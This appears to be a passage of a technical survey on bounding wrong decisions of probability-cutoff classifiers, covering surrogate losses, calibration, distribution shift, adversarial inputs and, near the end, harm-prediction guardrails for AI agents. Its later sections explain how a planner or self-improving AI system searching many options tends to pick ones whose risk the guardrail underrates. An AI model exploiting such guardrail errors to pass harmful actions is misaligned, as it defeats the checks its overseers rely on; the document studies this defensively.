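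A learner can often benefit from a large α without knowing its value. When the density of cases has a positive lower limit, the neighbourhood size in Audibert and Tsybakov's polynomial method depends on β and d but not on α, so the same rule learns faster when fewer cases lie near the cutoff. The methods of Kohler and Krzyżak also have this property. Without the density condition, however, Kohler and Krzyżak's averaging distance and the hybrid's list of functions both depend on α. Trees with a penalty on the number of leaves also require α, because Xu and colleagues' penalty raises the number of leaves to the power (1 + α)/(2 + α), which is 1/2 for α = 0 and 2/3 for α = 1. They suggest that this may be why practitioners tend to fix a maximum number of leaves instead.

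Adapting to the exponent doesn't reveal its value, because the exponent describes how η behaves at arbitrarily small distances from the cutoff and a finite sample has limited resolution. In the steady crossing from the section on the margin condition, only 0.25% of cases have a true probability within 0.1 percentage points of the cutoff. A million training examples include about 2,500 such cases, and the share of them with label 1 has a standard error of one percentage point, ten times the 0.1-point distance. Within that band η could flatten out (exponent 1/3), rise steadily (exponent 1) or jump from 49.9% to 50.1% (exponent ∞), and the data would look the same.

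This uncertainty is harmless at the present sample size, because even if every decision in the band were wrong, the excess risk would rise by at most 0.0025 × 0.002 = 0.000005. The exponent matters for predicting how much a larger sample would reduce the excess risk.

The share of cases near the cutoff can also be uncertain when it is large. In Yang's example, where the standard error in each cell is twice the height of a bump, the data could come from a population where η is exactly 50% everywhere or from one where η is either 50.25% or 49.75% everywhere. With ties excluded, the share of cases within 0.3 percentage points of the cutoff is 0% in the first population and 100% in the second.

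If we have a trustworthy bound ε on the uniform error, we don't need the exponent at all. A wrong decision then requires an estimate within ε of the cutoff and costs at most L·ε. Hence

excess risk ≤ L·ε·(share of cases whose estimate is within ε of c).

We can measure this share on new cases without knowing their outcomes. In the running example with ε = 0.01, about 2% of the estimates are within 0.01 of 1/2, and the bound is 0.0004, the same as the first comparison lemma gives with the true α and C₀. The difficulty is justifying ε. Barber's results show that this cannot be done from data without assumptions about η.

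## 2004 to 2014: from a small training loss to a bound on wrong decisions

The bounds so far start from the error of the estimate, which nobody can measure directly because η is unobserved. Developers can observe a model's loss, the average penalty that training tries to make small. Two papers showed how to turn a small loss into a bound on excess risk. Zhang's *Statistical Behavior and Consistency of Classification Methods Based on Convex Risk Minimization* (2004) did this for the main losses then in use. Bartlett, Jordan and McAuliffe's *Convexity, Classification, and Risk Bounds* (2006) found the best possible bound of this kind for any loss that is a function of the product of the score and a ±1 label.

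### Why training uses a substitute loss

The number of wrong predictions is hard to minimise directly. With a cutoff of 1/2, moving an estimate from 40% to 41% changes no prediction, so a training algorithm can't use the count to tell whether to raise or lower the estimate. Zhang notes that minimising the count is typically NP-hard, which means that no fast general method is known.

Practitioners therefore minimise a surrogate loss, usually a convex function of a score f. A positive score predicts label 1 and a negative score predicts label 0. In logistic regression, f is the estimated log-odds of label 1, so the estimated probability of label 1 is η̂ = 1/(1 + e^(−f)). The surrogate is the logarithmic loss, which in nats is −ln η̂ if the label is 1 and −ln(1 − η̂) if it is 0.

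Before 2004, according to Zhang, most researchers regarded surrogate losses as a computational shortcut. Zhang showed that minimising a surrogate loss generally amounts to estimating η, with each loss using a different measure of the distance between the estimate and the true value.

### The distance behind log loss

Suppose the true probability in some case is η and the model's estimate is q. The average log loss is then −η·ln q − (1 − η)·ln(1 − q). It is smallest at q = η, and what remains there is irreducible, since even the true probabilities would incur it. The rest is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from η to q:

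KL(η‖q) = η·ln(η/q) + (1 − η)·ln((1 − η)/(1 − q)).

The excess log loss D is the average of this divergence over all cases.

To compare D with the squared error, start at q = η and move q away. The divergence grows at the rate |q − η|/(q(1 − q)). Because q(1 − q) is never more than 1/4, the rate is at least four times the gap so far, and adding it up gives

KL(η‖q) ≥ 2·(η − q)².

This is Pinsker's inequality for two outcomes. Averaging over cases shows that the root-mean-square error is at most √(D/2), so an excess of 0.0002 nats limits the error to 0.01. A model that gives every fair coin a 51% chance of heads has an error of 0.01 and an excess of almost exactly 0.0002 nats.

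The earlier bounds now apply. In the classical setting, the excess risk is at most 0.02 by the basic inequality. In the running example, where η is uniform between 0 and 1 and the cutoff is 1/2, the second comparison lemma of Audibert and Tsybakov gives a bound of 0.0103.

### From 1/2 to a better power

We can get a tighter bound by counting only the loss in cases with wrong decisions. If the decision in a case is wrong, q and η are on opposite sides of 1/2. Moving q back to 1/2 would bring it closer to η, so the divergence is at least KL(η‖1/2), which is at least 2·(η − 1/2)², or half of (2η − 1)². The cost of the wrong decision is |2η − 1|. Let R be the excess risk and W the share of wrong decisions. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then gives

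R² ≤ 2·D·W.

Since W cannot exceed 1, R is at most √(2D). This is Zhang's bound for logistic regression, and it gives 0.02 for D = 0.0002, the same as the basic inequality. Zhang's proof covers other convex losses by a similar step. If the score is on the wrong side of zero, convexity implies that its excess loss is at least that of a score of zero.

A margin condition improves the bound by limiting W. As shown earlier, W is then at most a constant times R^(α/(1+α)). Inserting this into R² ≤ 2·D·W and solving for R gives

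R ≤ constant · D^((1+α)/(2+α)).

The exponent of D in the bound rises from 1/2 without a margin condition to 2/3 for α = 1, and to 1 under the strong margin condition, where R ≤ D/t₀. Bartlett and colleagues proved the general version in 2006, using a threshold to separate mistakes that add little to the risk from those that add more. The improvement requires no change to training and no knowledge of α. Audibert and Tsybakov note that their lemma for the root-mean-square error also follows from the 2006 result, which covers squared error among other losses.

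For the running example, the bound is R ≤ 2·D^(2/3). The last two columns of the table describe the most harmful errors, which push the cases nearest the cutoff just across it.

| Excess log loss D, in nats | Bound without a margin condition | Bound with α = 1 | Largest possible excess risk | Decisions flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.2 | 0.15 | 0.12 | 49% |
| 0.002 | 0.063 | 0.032 | 0.026 | 23% |
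| 0.0002 | 0.02 | 0.0068 | 0.0056 | 11% |
| 0.00002 | 0.0063 | 0.0015 | 0.0012 | 5% |

The bound is close to the true value in every row, so a better proof could tighten it only slightly. Reducing the excess loss tenfold cuts the largest possible excess risk by a factor of about 4.6, but the share of flipped decisions by a factor of only about 2.2. Even with an excess loss of 0.0002 nats, up to one decision in nine may be wrong.

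### Other losses

Bartlett and colleagues compute the best bound for each loss by finding the smallest excess loss that a wrong decision can cause. The bounds for the common losses are below, where D is now the excess of whichever loss the training uses.

| Loss | Typical use | Bound on the excess risk | Power of D when α = 1 | Estimates probabilities? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hinge | support vector machines | D | 1 | no |
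| Squared | least squares | √D | 2/3 | yes |
| Exponential | boosting (AdaBoost) | √(2D) | 2/3 | yes |
| Logarithmic | logistic regression | √(2D) | 2/3 | yes |

The hinge loss penalises a score in proportion to how far it falls short of 1 on the correct side. Its bound looks much the best, but Zhang points out that the score minimising the hinge loss is +1 wherever η is above 1/2 and −1 wherever η is below. A case at 55% and a case at 95% therefore get the same score, and such a score cannot be used with a cutoff of 1%. It is also a step function, which may be hard to approximate with a smooth model, in which case D is not small.

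More recent work examines how far this trade-off can be avoided. *Proper losses regret at least 1/2-order* (2024) studies proper losses, which are smallest on average when the estimate equals the true probability. As the excess loss goes to zero, the estimates must approach the true probabilities if and only if no other estimate gives an equally small average loss. Their error then generally shrinks no faster than the square root of the excess loss. This limit applies to the estimates but not to the decisions, and *Establishing Linear Surrogate Regret Bounds for Convex Smooth Losses* (2025) constructs smooth convex losses for which the bound on wrong decisions is proportional to D.

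Some surrogate losses look reasonable but have no useful bound. Bartlett and colleagues give the example of a loss equal to e^(−2m) when the score has the wrong sign and e^(−m) when it has the right one, where m is the score multiplied by +1 for label 1 and −1 for label 0. This loss is strictly convex and always decreases as m increases. But its slope changes abruptly at zero, so the best score is exactly zero for every case with a true probability between 1/3 and 2/3. Even a perfectly trained model would therefore give the same score to cases with probabilities of 40% and 60%. A convex loss has a useful bound exactly when it has a well-defined, negative slope at zero. Bartlett and colleagues call such losses classification-calibrated, which is unrelated to whether a particular model's probabilities are calibrated.

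### When the model cannot express the truth

These bounds compare the model's loss with the lowest loss that any function could achieve, including functions the model cannot represent. If a model with p adjustable parameters can represent η exactly, then in standard theory its excess log loss after fitting n examples is about p/(2n). With 100 parameters and 250,000 examples, that is 0.0002 nats. If the model cannot represent η, some excess loss remains no matter how much data is used to fit it. Kitagawa, Sakaguchi and Tetenov (2021) stress that the guarantee of approaching the optimal rule relies on the set of classifiers being rich enough to contain that rule.

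Without that richness, minimising the loss can select the worse of two rules. In Zhang's example, a coin lands heads with probability 99.9%, and the only two models available put that probability at 100% and 10%. The first model is better for predicting the next toss. But it gives tails probability zero, so its log loss becomes infinite as soon as one tail turns up. With enough data, minimising log loss therefore almost always selects the second model, which predicts tails. Squared error would choose the first. Zhang calls this a fundamental shortcoming of maximum likelihood when events are rare.

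The example is extreme, and a model that avoids estimates of exactly 0 or 1 won't fail this badly. But it is a reason not to assume that a lower log loss means better decisions when the excess is large. The bounds rule out bad decisions only when D is close to zero.

### Cutoffs other than 1/2

Zhang, like Bartlett and colleagues, assumes that false positives and false negatives cost the same. *Composite Binary Losses* (2009) observes that earlier work on surrogates had concentrated on losses that treat the two alike. One can handle unequal costs either by changing the training so that the model's natural cutoff of 1/2 becomes the desired one, or by estimating probabilities and moving the cutoff afterwards.

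Elkan worked out the exact adjustment for the first option. Multiplying the number of harmless training examples by c/(1 − c), by discarding some or reducing their weight, makes a cutoff of 1/2 behave like a cutoff of c. For c = 1%, one harmless example in 99 remains. A case with a true probability of 1% has odds of 1 to 99, and after the change its odds are even.

Elkan nevertheless recommends the second option, training on the data as they are and then applying the cutoff to the estimated probabilities, because rebalancing has little effect on how standard Bayesian and decision-tree methods learn. Some of these methods need their probabilities corrected first. Naive Bayes, which treats all features as independent, tends to rank cases correctly but to give probabilities too close to 0 or 1, so Elkan suggests finding a suitable cutoff by experiment. When harm is rare, standard pruning often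 shrinks a decision tree to a single group that predicts "no harm" for everyone, which is useless if missing a harm has serious consequences.

The second option also has a theory behind it. Reid and Williamson (2009), in *Information, Divergence and Risk for Binary Experiments*, use the fact that every proper loss is a weighted sum of decision costs over all possible cutoffs. With the weights for log loss from the first section, the divergence becomes

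KL(η‖q) = ∫ |η − c|/(c(1 − c)) dc, taken from one to the other.

A small excess log loss therefore limits the excess risk at every cutoff strictly between 0 and 1, including cutoffs not considered during training. *Surrogate regret bounds for generalized classification performance metrics* (2015) states such a bound for any cutoff and any loss whose excess is at least proportional to the squared error. With more than two classes, the misclassification costs are likewise used only to turn the probabilities into a decision, as *On loss functions and regret bounds for multi-category classification* (2020) explains. A support vector machine, by contrast, must be retrained whenever the costs change.

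Scott (2012), in *Calibrated asymmetric surrogate losses*, extended the method of Bartlett and colleagues to unequal costs. Many practitioners had adapted boosting and support vector machines by multiplying parts of the loss by hand-picked factors, mostly without checking whether this still led to the right decisions. Scott showed that a useful bound exists exactly when, for every η other than the cutoff, the score with the lowest average loss is on the correct side.

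We can work out Scott's bound for log loss at a cutoff c of at most 1/2. A case on the wrong side of the cutoff has a divergence of at least KL(η‖c), because an estimate just across the cutoff is the least wrong of the wrong ones. For the same distance from c, this minimum is smaller when η is above the cutoff, so missed harms are the harder kind of mistake to detect. The result is

KL(c + r‖c) ≤ D, where r = excess risk / L.

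At c = 1% and D = 0.0002, r is at most 0.00205. With L = 100 and b = 1, the excess risk is at most 0.21 per case, while Pinsker's inequality and the basic inequality together give 1, which is no better than the guarantee from blocking everything. The improvement comes from the weight 1/(c(1 − c)). Near a cutoff c, an error of size Δ adds about

Δ²/(2c(1 − c))

to the log loss. That is 2Δ² at a cutoff of 1/2 and roughly 50Δ² at 1%.

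### A rare harm that barely changes the loss

The errors that matter at a 1% cutoff are small in absolute terms, and squaring makes them smaller still, so a penalty 25 times as large is less reassuring than it may seem.

Suppose that 1% of cases have a true probability of harm of 2%, and the model rates each of them just under the 1% cutoff. All other estimates are exact. The divergence in each underrated case is

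0.02·ln(0.02/0.01) + 0.98·ln(0.98/0.99) ≈ 0.0139 − 0.0099 ≈ 0.0039 nats.

(The approximation 50Δ² gives 0.005, which is slightly too high because the penalty weakens as the probability rises above 1%.) Averaged over all cases, the loss rises by only 0.00004 nats. Yet the rule allows all the underrated cases, which the optimal rule would block. With L = 100, each has an expected loss of 2 instead of 1.

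If the other 99% of cases have a true probability of 0.1%, the irreducible loss is about 0.0088 nats, so the extra 0.00004 nats from the mistake raises the total by less than half a percent. A developer watching the loss fall during training would hardly notice the increase.

Lower cutoffs make this worse. When the cutoff c is small, a case with true probability 2c that is rated just under c adds about 0.39·c nats to the log loss. That is 0.0039 nats at a cutoff of 1%, but only 0.00039 at 0.1%. If b stays at 1, lowering the cutoff to 0.1% raises L to 1,000, and the wrong decision still adds 1 to the expected cost.

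Rebalancing the data as in Elkan's theorem is of limited help in this example. Keeping one harmless case in 99 raises the excess log loss to about 0.0015 nats, nearly 40 times its value without rebalancing. But the irreducible loss also rises, to about 0.31 nats, because the remaining cases are much harder to predict, so the mistake still accounts for only about half a percent of the total.

More serious errors are much easier to see in the average loss. In the table of a thousand invented cases, one case has a 30% chance of harm, but the model rates it at 0.9%, a divergence of 0.81 nats. This case alone raises the average loss by 0.0008 nats, about 20 times as much as the whole group of underrated cases above. The average excess log loss over all thousand cases is 0.0017 nats, and this case contributes almost half of it. Most of the rest comes from the 90 cases with a true probability of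 5% and an estimate of 8%, which the rule correctly blocks.

### Calibration does not settle single cases

A model is calibrated if, among the cases it rates at 10%, harm follows in 10%, and likewise for every other rating. Calibration is useful in practice because anyone can check it by counting outcomes. But it only restricts the average of η among cases with the same rating, so a calibrated model can still be inaccurate in individual cases.

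Suppose a model rates 1,000 cases at 0.9%, when harm is impossible in 970 of them and has a probability of 30% in the other 30. The average probability is 0.9%, so the model is perfectly calibrated on this group. At a 1% cutoff, the rule allows all 1,000 cases, with an expected loss of 900. The optimal rule blocks the 30 dangerous cases, with an expected loss of 30. The excess risk is 0.87 per case, not far below the 0.97 for blocking everything.

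Excess log loss does register this failure. Let m be the average true probability among all cases with the same rating. Then

D = average of KL(η‖m) + average of KL(m‖η̂).

The first term measures how much the true probabilities differ among cases with the same rating. In this example it is 0.033 nats, many times the excess in the earlier examples. The second term measures miscalibration and is zero here. Adjusting the ratings until they match the observed frequencies removes the second term but does not change the first.

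Calibration is still useful because no other way of turning a calibrated model's ratings into decisions has a lower expected loss than applying the cutoff c directly. The 0.87 in the example arises because the rating doesn't reflect a distinction present in x, and only a better rating can reduce it.

Multicalibration, a recent approach, tests calibration separately within many overlapping groups, such as age bands, regions and their combinations. It would expose the error in the example if the 30 dangerous cases shared a recognisable feature and someone had included that feature in the test. It cannot cover every possible group. If no case recurs, dangerous cases scattered without a pattern go undetected, as in the earlier discussion of Barber's result.

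### The excess loss is unknown too

We can measure a model's total loss on a test set, but to find D we would have to subtract the irreducible loss, which depends on the unknown η.

Suppose a model rates every case at 1% in the two populations that illustrated Barber's result, giving a total loss of 0.056 nats in both. All of this loss is irreducible in the population where every case has a 1% risk, so the model is perfect there, but all of it is excess in the population where 1% of cases are certain to end in harm. Without assumptions about η, the only upper limit on D is the total loss. By Pinsker's inequality, a D of 0.056 allows a root-mean-square error of almost 17 percentage points, which is too large to help at a 1% cutoff. The limit is useful only where outcomes are so predictable that the total loss is close to zero.

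Comparing two models on the same cases partly avoids the problem. The irreducible loss is the same for both and cancels, so the difference in their losses equals the difference in their excess losses. If the second model's loss is 0.001 nats lower, the first model's excess loss is at least 0.001 nats.

Detecting a small difference in loss takes a lot of data. In the rare-harm example, a second model that correctly rates the underrated cases at 2% would have a loss 0.00004 lower than the first model's. For this difference to reach two standard errors, the test needs about 250,000 cases. About 2,500 of them would be underrated cases, with around 50 harms instead of the 25 expected from the first model's ratings. Detecting the same excess by measuring the first model's total loss would take about 130 million cases, even if the irreducible loss were known exactly.

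The comparison gives only a lower limit on D, but the bounds on excess risk need an upper limit. Two models trained on the same data may also score the same cases too low, and an error they share does not affect the comparison.

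## 2016 to 2026: when cases change or are chosen in response to the rule

All the bounds so far average over one distribution of cases, and they apply only if the rule is then used on cases from that distribution. But a bank that expands to a new city gets different applicants, and applicants who learn how the bank decides may change what they write on the form.

### A different mix of cases

Suppose η and the estimate η̂ stay the same and only the frequencies of the cases change. If no case becomes more than M times as common, the average of any nonnegative quantity grows at most M-fold. This applies to the average error, the mean squared error, the excess risk and the share of cases near the cutoff. The root-mean-square error grows at most √M-fold. The margin condition still holds with the same exponent α and a constant of at most M·C₀.

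An M-fold increase can be serious. In the table of a thousand invented cases, the rule wrongly allows one case with a 30% chance of harm. If that kind of case becomes 50 times as common, it makes up 5% of all cases and alone adds 1.5 to the expected loss per case, while blocking everything gives a loss of only 1 per case. The model's average error is still only 1.8 percentage points. If the new cases include kinds that never occurred before, no finite M exists, and we can't infer anything about them from the average error on the old cases.

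When the mix of cases changes, a uniform error bound still holds if it covers the new cases, but the margin exponent and constant may change. In the running example (η uniform, cutoff 1/2), a uniform error of ε = 0.01 limits the excess risk to 0.0004 because only 2% of cases lie within 0.01 of the cutoff. If all the new cases come from that band, every decision may be wrong, and the excess risk can reach 2ε = 0.02, the limit that the basic inequality gives without a margin condition. This happens if every new case has a true probability just under 51% and an estimate just under 50%.

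A root-mean-square error of 0.01 gives less protection. The most harmful errors of that size flip every decision within 5.3 points of the cutoff. If all the new cases are spread evenly over that band, cases there become only about nine times as common, but the excess risk rises from 0.0056 to 0.053.

### Learning from old data

The distribution may also change between training and use. Kpotufe and Martinet (2018), in *Marginal Singularity, and the Benefits of Labels in Covariate-Shift*, assume that η is the same for old and new cases and is β-smooth with β at most 1. They impose the margin condition on the distribution of new cases. A transfer exponent γ measures how thinly the old data cover the places where new cases fall. Within a distance r of a new case, the old distribution's share of cases must be at least a constant times r^γ times the new distribution's share.

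A finite M gives γ = 0. If the new cases are spread evenly along a line and the density of old cases falls to zero like |x|^γ at one point, the exponent is γ. The exponent is infinite if new cases appear where there were no old ones.

Suppose there are n labeled old cases and n′ labeled new ones, and the new cases are reasonably dense throughout their region. The excess risk on new cases then falls like

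(n^((2β+d)/(2β+d+γ)) + n′)^(−β(1+α)/(2β+d)).

With no new labels, the excess risk rate is n^(−β(1+α)/(2β+d+γ)), as if the problem had γ more dimensions. With β = d = 1 and γ = 3, a million old examples give about the same excess risk as a thousand new ones, ignoring constants. A lower bound matches the rate when αβ ≤ d. It applies even to a learner that knows the exact distributions of old and new cases, so collecting more unlabeled cases does not improve the rate.

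Cai and Wei (2019), in *Transfer Learning for Nonparametric Classification*, study the reverse situation, where the mix of cases stays roughly the same and η changes. For example, most of the training labels may come from crowd workers and only a few from experts. Cai and Wei assume that the old and new η are always on the same side of 1/2, so the optimal rule does not change. They also assume that if the new η is at distance u from 1/2, the old one is at least a constant times u^λ away. Under a margin condition on the new η, n old examples are then worth about n^((2β+d)/(2βλ+d)) new ones. With λ = 2 and β = d = 1, a million old examples are worth about 4,000 new ones. Liu, Li and Shang (2020), in *A Computationally Efficient Classification Algorithm in Posterior Drift Model*, extend the theory to smooth old and new distributions and find that the form of the rate depends on which is smoother.

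The same-side assumption is hard to defend at a low cutoff. If harm becomes twice as likely in every case, the right decision at a 1% cutoff changes for every case whose old probability was between 0.5% and 1%. Such a change also weakens a uniform error bound, which rises from ε to ε + δ if η moves by up to δ.

### Perturbed inputs

An adversary may be able to alter each case slightly before the rule sees it, for instance by changing a few pixels of an image. Zhang, Peng and Yang (2026), in *Nonparametric Classification under Adversarial Attacks*, let the adversary move x by any distance up to r, knowing both the rule and the true label. They compare the resulting error rate with that of the optimal rule on unaltered cases. For every rule and every distribution, the difference is at most

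(ordinary excess risk) + (share of cases within r of a point where the rule decides differently)

and at least half of this sum.

The second term depends on distances between feature values, which the margin condition doesn't restrict. Suppose x is uniform between 0 and 1 and η jumps from 10% to 90% at x = 1/2. The strong margin condition holds, and the optimal rule is wrong 10% of the time. With r = 0.005, the adversary can cause an error in every case within 0.005 of the jump, which raises the error rate for those cases from 10% to 100%. They make up 1% of all cases, so the overall error rate rises by 0.9 percentage points.

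An attack does less harm if it does not depend on the learned rule. Moving x by r changes a β-smooth η by at most a constant times r^β, which resembles a uniform error of that size. Zhang and colleagues cite a 2021 result by Xing and others that such attacks cause a loss of order r^(β(1+α)). With α = β = 1 and r = 0.01, that is 0.0001, ignoring constants. An adversary who responds to the learned rule can cause a loss of order r, or 0.01.

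Zhang and colleagues prove that, when the density of cases lies between two positive limits, the best achievable worst-case rate is n^(−β(1+α)/(2β+d)) plus a term for the attack. The attack term is r^(β(1+α)/(β+1)) when αβ < 1 and r when αβ > 1. At αβ = 1 it is r, with an extra logarithm if β > 1. The attack term does not depend on n, and it remains even if η is known exactly. When η is smoother in some directions than in others, only the least smooth direction affects the attack term.

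A learner can reduce the damage by smoothing more heavily. This removes small regions where the rule's decision differs from its surroundings, along with much of the boundary that an adversary could exploit. But the decision is correct in some of those regions, so ordinary accuracy suffers. With d = β = 1, α = 1/2 and r = n^(−1/2), the best rate under attack is n^(−3/8). A rule that keeps the best ordinary rate can guarantee only n^(−1/3) under attack. With a million examples, these rates are 0.0056 and 0.01, ignoring constants.

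### Searching among options

Unusual cases can also arise because someone searches for options that pass the rule. A planner that examines many options and keeps one the model rates acceptable will tend to choose one whose risk the model underestimates, even if nobody intends to exploit the model's errors.

Suppose the cutoff is 10% and every available option has a true risk of 11%. The model's errors are independent and normally distributed, with mean zero and a standard deviation of one percentage point. An option passes if the model underestimates its risk by more than one point, which happens with probability 16%. With 20 options, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.84²⁰, or 97%.

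| True risk above the cutoff | Chance that one option passes | At least one of 20 | At least one of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 16% | 97% | nearly 100% |
| 2 points | 2.3% | 37% | nearly 100% |
| 3 points | 0.13% | 2.7% | 74% |

With b = 1, the 10% cutoff corresponds to L = 10, and acting on an 11% option adds 0.1 to the expected loss. The excess loss is therefore 0.016 with a single option and 0.097 with 20. The model's errors have an average size of 0.8 points over all options, which gives a bound of 0.08 under the basic inequality. The excess loss with 20 options is higher than this because the inequality applies to the average error on the options kept. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026), which concerns AI systems that propose and accept changes to themselves, analyzes the same situation for a harmful change with a noisy measured effect. The mean error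 of an accepted change is 1.53 standard deviations, although the errors of all proposed changes average zero. In the planner's case, an 11% option that passes has an average rating of about 9.5%.

If the planner draws K options from the old distribution, the chance that it keeps an option of any particular kind is at most K times the chance that a single draw is of that kind. The earlier bounds therefore hold with M = K. No such limit applies if the planner adjusts an option step by step to improve its rating, because it may reach an option that random draws would almost never produce.

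Smith and Winkler (2006) show in *The Optimizer's Curse* that if we choose the option with the highest estimated value, we should expect its true value to be lower than the estimate, even if every estimate is unbiased. Their 2007 correction puts this expected disappointment at 0.85 standard deviations for three equally good options. If the true values are one standard deviation apart, the disappointment is 0.54 rather than the 0.22 originally published, and at three standard deviations it is 0.07. The disappointment does no harm if the chosen option is still the best one. With a cutoff, however, underestimating a risk can lead us to accept a case we should have refused.

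Smith and Winkler recommend a Bayesian adjustment, which moves each estimate towards the value expected before the analysis. Suppose the true risks of the planner's options are normally distributed around 13%, with a standard deviation of one percentage point, the same as that of the model's errors. The adjusted estimate is then halfway between 13% and the model's rating, so a rating of 9.5% becomes 11.25% and the option fails. This correction works however many options the planner examines, but only if the mean and standard deviation are right for the options its search produces.

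More data and separate evaluation do not always solve the problem. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026) gives an example in which the benefit of a treatment rises in proportion to the dose, from 0 to 1, until the dose reaches 99% of the maximum, then falls steeply to zero. A straight line through the origin, fitted to unlimited data from random doses, has a mean squared error of only 0.0033. Because the line keeps rising, an optimiser picks the maximum dose, where the predicted benefit is 0.995 and the true benefit is zero. Evaluating that dose with a second line fitted to fresh data would give the same wrong prediction.

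Bastani and colleagues also simulated the assignment of refugees to cities, in a setting where no assignment could beat a random one. The standard method, which uses a predictive model to evaluate the assignments, still gave estimated employment gains of around 60%. Published estimates for real programmes range from 22% to 75%. Of 55 papers in *Management Science* that optimised decisions with an estimated model, 53 used a model to evaluate the result.

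### When people adapt and predictions change outcomes

People affected by a rule may themselves search for changes that would get them accepted. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of a school that admits students partly by the number of books in their parents' home, which parents can raise by filling an attic with unread books. In the paper's model, someone publishes a rule, and each person then changes their features if acceptance is worth more to them than the cost of the change.

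Suppose a bank refuses loans at an estimated default probability of 10% or more, and every applicant can lower the estimate by up to two points without becoming a safer borrower. Applicants at 11% can now get just under 10% and be accepted. If the bank knows how far applicants can move, it can lower its cutoff to 8% and accept the same people as before the gaming began. But applicants at 9%, who would have qualified without gaming, now have to lower their estimates to get a loan. Hardt and colleagues found efficient methods that come arbitrarily close to the best possible accuracy when the cost of changing features is separable, meaning it splits into one part for the original features and one for the new ones, but for general costs even coming reasonably close is NP-hard.

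Gaming changes η as well as the mix of cases. A form that used to come only from applicants with a 9.9% risk now also comes from applicants with an 11% risk, so the true default probability for that form rises. A uniform error bound from before the gaming may therefore no longer hold.

Predictions can also change the outcomes themselves. A bank that considers a customer risky may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) study what happens when a model is repeatedly retrained on data produced while its previous version was in use. In one of their examples, the outcome is 0 whenever the model predicts at least 1/2 and 1 whenever it predicts less, so retraining alternates forever between predicting 0 and predicting 1. Something similar could happen if warnings led to precautions that always prevented the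 harm. The next dataset would contain no harm, so the retrained model would give no warnings and the harm would return.

Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges if

ρ = s·B/G < 1.

Here s is how far the data distribution moves per unit of change in the model's parameters, B limits how quickly the slope of the loss can change, and G is the minimum curvature of the loss. With ρ = 0.5, each round of retraining at least halves the distance to a stable model, one that is optimal for the data it produces. At ρ = 1 or above, retraining can fail to converge. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) shows that for ρ only slightly above 1, finding even an approximately stable model by any method is as hard as computing a Nash equilibrium in a general game, for which no efficient algorithm is known.

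A stable model can still perform badly. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) describes an example with ρ between 1/2 and 1 in which retraining converges to the model with the highest loss on the data it produces. A developer who compared the model's predictions only with current outcomes would see no reason to change it.

### What each remedy costs

One remedy is to measure harm among the cases the planner chooses. If no harm occurs in 299 independently chosen cases, we can conclude with 95% confidence that the average probability of harm among such cases is below 1%. Testing many candidate rules on the same data requires more cases. *ShiftGuard* (Gogulapati, 2026) tested 315 rules for deciding when to accept an image classifier's answer, with a correction that makes all the bounds hold together at 95% confidence. With that correction, confirming a 1% limit would take 871 accepted cases with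 no errors. Even at a 5% limit, for two of the five scores it compared, no rule could be certified with 250 labeled images.

Like calibration, such a test limits only the average risk, not the risk in each case. If harm is severe, the test may be unacceptable, because it means letting the harm happen. The test also has to be repeated whenever the rule, the planner or the applicants change. For repeated retraining, Perdomo and colleagues' guarantee requires a sample of order 1/(s·δ)^m in each round, up to a logarithmic factor, where δ is the desired distance from the stable model and m is the number of variables. With s·δ = 0.1 and m = 10, that is about 10^10 cases.

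Past data can replace a new trial if the earlier decisions were random with known probabilities. We use only the cases where the past decision matches the new rule's, and give more weight to matches that were unlikely. Bastani and colleagues recommend this approach because it is unbiased however wrong the model is. But the estimates can be very noisy. If past decisions match the new rule's 1% of the time, only about 100 of 10,000 records are informative.

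Another remedy is to limit the search. Fewer options mean a smaller M, but the planner may miss the best one. Keeping the search close to past choices has a similar drawback, since the planner can improve on them only a little. A stricter cutoff allows a wider search. In the example with 11% options, a single option has a 16% chance of passing the 10% cutoff. With 20 options, lowering the cutoff to 8.6% keeps the chance that at least one passes at 16%. With 1,000 options, the cutoff has to be 7.4%. The planner then has to reject many acceptable options, and the calculation depends on errors being independent and normal. If a few options have much larger errors than expected under a normal distribution, a wide search will probably find one of them.

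With a uniform error bound ε, the number of options doesn't matter. If the rule allows only options rated below c − ε, every option it allows has a true risk below c. It may needlessly block options with true risks between c − 2ε and c, with a loss of at most 2·L·ε each. At a 1% cutoff with L = 100 and ε equal to 0.1 percentage points, this loss is at most 0.2 per option. The bound has to cover every option the search can reach, including those unlike anything in the training data. Kpotufe and Martinet note that no uniform bound is possible when the density of cases varies freely.

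## 2024 to 2026: cutoffs on an AI system's predicted harm

A uniform error bound would protect a cutoff rule from any planner, but one cannot be established from data alone. Two proposals by Yoshua Bengio and co-authors rely on other assumptions to make cutoffs safe for AI systems. In both, a model estimates the probability that an action or answer will cause harm, and a guardrail blocks it if the estimate exceeds the cutoff. The 2024 proposal deals with uncertainty about which theory of the world is true, and the 2026 proposal deals with errors in the trained model.

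### The most pessimistic plausible theory

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) starts from a list of theories about the world, one of which is true. Each theory gives a probability of harm for every action. Bayes' rule weights each theory by its prior weight and how well it fits the data.

The usual estimate of harm is the weighted average over theories. Suppose the risk of an action is 0.1% under theory A, which has a weight of 95%, and 30% under theory B, which has a weight of 5%. The average is 1.6%, so a rule with a 2% cutoff allows the action. If the weights are right, this is the best choice on average, even though the risk is 30% if B is true.

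The proposed guardrail uses the highest probability of harm that any plausible theory gives. A theory counts as plausible if its weight is at least a fraction θ of the combined weight of itself and all theories ranked above it. In the example, if θ is at most 0.05, B is plausible, so the guardrail uses 30% as the probability of harm and blocks the action.

Let β be the acceptable chance that the guarantee fails. (In earlier sections, β was the smoothness of η.) If θ is below β times the prior weight of the true theory, then with probability at least 1 − β the true theory always stays plausible. In that case, the guardrail's figure is at least the true probability of harm for every action at every time.

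The proof follows the inverse of the true theory's weight as data arrive. This number does not rise on average, because the true theory generates the data, so the chance that it ever grows by a factor of 1/β is at most β. If it never grows that much, the true theory keeps more than β times its prior weight, which is enough to remain plausible. The argument does not require independent data, so it also applies when an agent's actions affect what it observes.

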